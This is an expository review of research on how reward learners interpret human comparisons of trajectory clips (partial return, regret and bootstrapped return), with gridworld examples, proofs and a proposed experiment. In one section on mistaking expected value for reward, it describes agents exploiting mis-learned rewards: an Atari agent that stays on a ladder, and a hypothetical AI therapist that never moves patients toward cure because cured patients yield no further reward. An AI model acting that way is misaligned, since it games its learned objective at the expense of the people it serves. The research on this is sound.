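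They also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue prompts without toxic language. SP3O compared single sentences, while online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O for the same amount of change to the model. With up to 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner than the other two.

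The experiments don't test whether people can make the forecasts the model requires. For the robots, a formula generated the answers from the true rewards. In place of a forecast, it used the rewards the agent went on to collect in the same attempt, so the simulated person could in effect see the future. The algorithm also received 50 answers for every pair. With 1,000-step attempts and 20-step segments, that comes to more than 11 million answers over a full training run, and Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. In the language test, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence by itself, so the answers contained no forecast.

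## Mistaken beliefs and the rival model of bootstrapped return

A person's beliefs about the world affect both what they expect an agent to do and which decision they think is best. Someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will disapprove of an agent that walks toward it, even if they would be glad to see it cross. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy argue that a learner using the regret model can mistake such a belief for a goal.

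In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps. A person may believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. That person prefers the clip with the single step left. If the learner's model of the grid correctly has no wraparound, and the learner assumes that the person shares this model, it will infer a large reward on the left to explain the choice.

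### Three scores for a clip

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways to score a segment:

$$\text{partial return: } \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{cumulative advantage: } \sum_{t} A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{bootstrapped return: } \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + \bar V(s_{|\sigma|}).$$

Cumulative advantage is negated regret, so a preference model that uses it is the regret model. The *bootstrapped return* adds the rewards in the clip to $\bar V$, the return that the person expects from the clip's final state. The person may be wrong about this return, and need not assume that the agent will act optimally. The score used in SP3O also includes an expected future return, but the guarantee weakens as the person's forecasts get worse.

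If $\bar V$ is zero everywhere, bootstrapped return is the same as partial return. It is also close to deterministic regret, which with its sign reversed is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{|\sigma|}) - V^*(s_0).$$

When the person's expectations equal the optimal values, bootstrapped return differs from the regret-based score only by omitting the value of the start state. If two clips start in the same state, their start values cancel in the comparison, so both scores predict the same choice.

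### A gate the person thinks is locked

Suppose an agent at a junction can reach its goal by a grass path in three moves or by a paved road in five. Every move has a reward of −1. A gate at the end of the grass path is open, but the person believes it is locked. The learner has a correct map and knows every reward except $g$, the reward for each move along the grass path.

The person expects a return of −5 from the junction and −4 from the first paved cell. From the first grass cell they expect −6, because they think the agent would have to turn back. They make two comparisons:

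1. One clip shows a step from the junction onto the grass, and the other shows a step onto the pavement. The bootstrapped returns are −7 and −5, so the person chooses the pavement 88% of the time. Under the person's beliefs the regrets are 2 and 0, which gives the same percentage.
2. One clip shows a step onto the grass and back to the junction, and the other shows a step onto the pavement and back. Both cost 2 and end at the junction, so the person chooses each half the time.

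From the first comparison, a partial return learner infers that a step on grass is worth 2 less than a step on pavement, so $g = -3$. The regret learner computes values with the gate open, so the step onto the grass is worth $3g$, the total for the whole path, and the step onto the pavement is worth −5. A gap of 2 then gives $3g = -7$, or $g \approx -2.33$. The bootstrapped return learner can't yet distinguish a person who dislikes grass from one who expects little from the grass path.

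The second comparison answers that question. Both clips end at the junction, so the person's expectations cancel, and the even split means that $g = -1$. Given this value, the first comparison implies that the person expects 2 less from the grass cell than from the paved one. For the other two learners, the second comparison is also evidence for $g = -1$, but this conflicts with the value they inferred from the first, so their estimates fall between the two. With equal numbers of each comparison, the results are as follows.

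| Learner's model | Estimate of $g$ | Estimated return on grass | Route the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1.80 | −5.4 | Paved |
| Regret | −2.12 | −6.4 | Paved |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 | −3 | Grass |

The compromise depends on which clips people see. If only a third of the comparisons are of the first kind, the partial return learner estimates $g$ at −1.52 and its agent takes the grass path, while the regret learner estimates $g$ at −1.99 and its agent still takes the road. The mistake can also carry over to other maps. With $g = -2.12$, an agent would choose ten paved moves over five on grass, even on a map with no gate.

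If the learner can give every move its own reward, the regret model fits both comparisons perfectly, so the designer sees no conflict between them that could signal a problem. The learner can use the person's mistaken advantages as rewards: −2 for stepping onto the grass, 0 for stepping back, 0 for stepping onto the pavement and −2 for stepping back from it.

A clip of the agent walking through the gate might correct the person's belief. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to people who learn about the environment from the clips. But a designer can't plan to show people the right clip without knowing what they are wrong about.

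### How bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result under two assumptions. The first is that a reward function describes what the person wants in the long run. The person prefers behavior with a higher average reward per step and, if the averages are equal, behavior that collects more reward along the way.

The second assumption is that the person imagines how each clip will continue, using the same policy and transition probabilities for both, and prefers the clip that is better when taken together with its continuation. The imagined policy and probabilities can be wrong, but the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run must not depend on where the clip ended.

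Under these assumptions, at least one pair of functions $(r, \bar V)$ fits all the person's preferences, and in every pair that fits, $r$ correctly describes the person's goals. The proof constructs a fit in which the person's beliefs shift $r$ only by a constant, the average reward they expect per step. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that continues forever. The grid is such a task if the agent stays at the goal after reaching it.

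Like the regret theorem of Knox and colleagues, this result doesn't require logistic noise. But it requires people to compare clips of every length, while the regret theorem works with any single length. The long clips take the place of choices between lotteries. Suppose an agent could play the earlier lottery repeatedly. The rewards in a clip with one win and one loss would total 1 if the prize were 11 and −1 if it were 9. Comparing that clip with one of two safe actions that ends in the same state would therefore show whether gambling is worthwhile, even if people made no mistakes.

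A reward function learned this way remains valid if the transition probabilities change, whereas regret comparisons determine a reward function only for the original task. But the proof assumes that the person sees the full state and that the reward depends only on the state and action.

Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method on a five-by-five grid where the top right corner had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0. They simulated two people who both wanted the robot to go to that corner. One knew the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so this person placed a high value on every corner. The method recovered the shared reward function from either person's answers about short random clips.

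The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 when the clips in each pair ended in different cells. Learning was slower when the person's expectations varied more between states, and faster when both clips ended in the same cell. The simulated people followed exactly the model that the learner assumed, so the test provides no evidence about real people. Also, 15,000 comparisons is a lot for such a small grid, and Knox and colleagues collected far fewer from people for a grid four times the size.

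### Reading one kind of choice as another

A learner can't be sure which score people use. Marklund and Van Roy therefore work out what each learner recovers from each kind of choice, given unlimited data. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward function matches the person's goals, and "no" means it may not. For the two rows about regret, they assume the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

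| People choose by | Partial return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return learner succeeds with partial return choices because it can set $\bar V$ to zero, but the regret learner can fail with them even if the person has no false beliefs. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, an agent in a good or bad state can stay or move to the other one. In the good state, staying has a slightly negative reward, say −0.1, and moving has a reward of 0. In the bad state, both actions have a reward of −1. The agent should stay in the good state, since going back and forth loses an average of 0.5 per step.

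A person who compares single actions by partial return chooses moving over staying in the good state 52% of the time. The regret learner assumes that the person has already accounted for what happens in the bad state, so it concludes that moving is the better decision. Its agent leaves the good state and does much worse.

This argument is clear if both clips start in the same state. If people also compare clips from different states, and the highest advantage in each state is fixed at zero, the best-fitting advantages for staying and moving are equal in the good state. Knox and colleagues' simpler method fits advantages without this constraint, and an agent that acts greedily on them leaves the good state whether or not the comparisons include clips from different states.

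If people judge by regret and have correct beliefs, all three learners succeed, because exact advantages can replace rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this holds even when the advantages are measured against a policy that isn't optimal.

The proof relies on values canceling from one step to the next, which fails when the agent doesn't land where the person expects. Suppose the robot is at the left edge and the person believes the grid wraps around. Another step left looks optimal to them, so its advantage is 0. If the learner uses this as a reward, the robot can push against the wall forever without losing any reward. The bootstrapped return learner makes the same mistake, because the person's false advantages and a $\bar V$ of zero fit the answers perfectly. It avoided the problem with the two gate comparisons because both pairs of clips started at the junction, where regret and bootstrapped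 return predict the same choices.

The "no" for a regret learner facing bootstrapped return choices does not hold in every case. Marklund and Van Roy justify it with the case where $\bar V$ is zero, which reduces to the earlier example of the good and bad states. If the person's expectations are correct, transitions are deterministic, and paired clips share a start state, the regret learner interprets the choices correctly.

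### Mistaking expected value for reward

Most methods assume partial return, so it matters what they learn from people who choose by bootstrapped return. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that these methods can learn the person's expectations as if they were rewards. If people compare single transitions from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward for each state is $\bar V$ plus a constant. With longer clips, the methods recover a mixture of reward and value.

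They measure the mixture by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, the learned reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*.$$

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or continue to the goal. The goal has a large reward, say 100, and returns the agent to the common state. An agent that always moves on averages 0.97 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

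The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Measured from the common state, its value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99. If $\beta$ is 0.03, the learned reward for the intermediate state is about 1.9. Moving on appears to earn only about 1.0 per step, so the agent stays there and does as badly as possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed $\beta$ above zero if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. The danger arises when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit but the agent can easily remain in or return to states that lead to them. For instance, an AI therapist might keep helping patients resist a compulsion for one minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would provide no further reward.

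That example is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues also describe a real one from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and the agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Their theorem about small values of $\beta$ covers only the three-state example.

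If the learner instead mistakes exact optimal advantages for rewards, the agent in the three-state example leaves the intermediate state, because staying there has an optimal advantage of −1.97. Unlike bootstrapped return, the advantage subtracts the value of the start state, so the agent gets credit for progress but not for remaining in a promising place. The usual assumption of partial return is therefore less dangerous if people judge by regret than by bootstrapped return, although errors in the learned advantages can still cause harmful loops.

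### The case for regret

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model for people who understand the task. Before comparing clips, their participants learned the rules of the delivery task and controlled the van themselves. The researchers then tested their understanding and discarded the answers of those who scored poorly.

Even these participants faced some uncertainty, because Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad behavior was easy to spot but optimal behavior was usually hard to work out. However, struggling to find the best behavior in a task one understands correctly is different from having mistaken beliefs about the task. Training also isn't always possible. As Marklund and Van Roy point out, one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people can't make well themselves.

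The human data support regret more directly. Knox and colleagues found that when pairs of clips had the same difference in partial return, people tended to favor the clip whose state value improved more from start to end. When the researchers fitted a model with a separate weight for start values to people's answers, that weight also suggested that start states matter. Reward learning with regret did at least as well as reward learning with a score that omits the start value.

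Those tests used state values calculated from the true reward function, so they don't rule out a version of bootstrapped return based on people's own expectations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that model to future work. Marklund and Van Roy note that they could add a term for the start state to their model, which would then include deterministic regret as a special case.

Bootstrapped return also has a practical drawback because the learner has to estimate both the rewards and what the person expects from each state, whereas a regret learner calculates the optimal values from the rewards. The regret learner's method is a disadvantage if the person is mistaken, but it needs fewer comparisons if they aren't. If the person knew that the gate was open, they would choose the step onto the grass 88% of the time, and the regret learner could infer from that percentage alone that $g = -1$.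 The bootstrapped return learner would still need the second comparison.

### An experiment to separate the models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the clips in each pair start in the same state, which makes regret and bootstrapped return hard to tell apart. A better test would use clips that start in different states and end in the same one. Whatever return the person expects from that final state then cancels, so bootstrapped return predicts that only the rewards within the clips matter, while regret predicts that the start states matter too.

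The map with the gate would work for this. Researchers could teach everyone the same rewards, but tell one group that the gate is open and the other that it is locked. They would ask both groups the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" and never show the gate in a clip.

In the first pair, one clip would again show a step from the junction onto the grass, and the other a step from the junction onto the pavement. In the second pair, both clips would show a step back to the junction, one from the first grass cell and the other from the first paved cell. The table gives the predicted chance that people choose the grass clip in each pair.

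| Pair | What people believe | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the junction | Gate open | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Leaving the junction | Gate locked | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Returning to the junction | Gate open | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Returning to the junction | Gate locked | 50% | 88% | 50% |

The second pair separates regret from bootstrapped return. If people judge by regret and think the gate is open, turning back from the grass seems to waste two moves, while turning back from the pavement loses nothing overall because the grass path is short enough to make up for it. If they think the gate is locked, these judgments reverse. If people judge by bootstrapped return, both groups should split evenly.

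Researchers could already run part of this test on the answers Knox and colleagues published, which include pairs of clips with different start states and the same terminal state. If start values predict people's choices when partial returns are equal, that would count against bootstrapped return without a start term. But Knox and colleagues taught all participants the true rules, so only a new experiment with false beliefs could show whether people's answers depend on the true start values or the ones they believe to be true.
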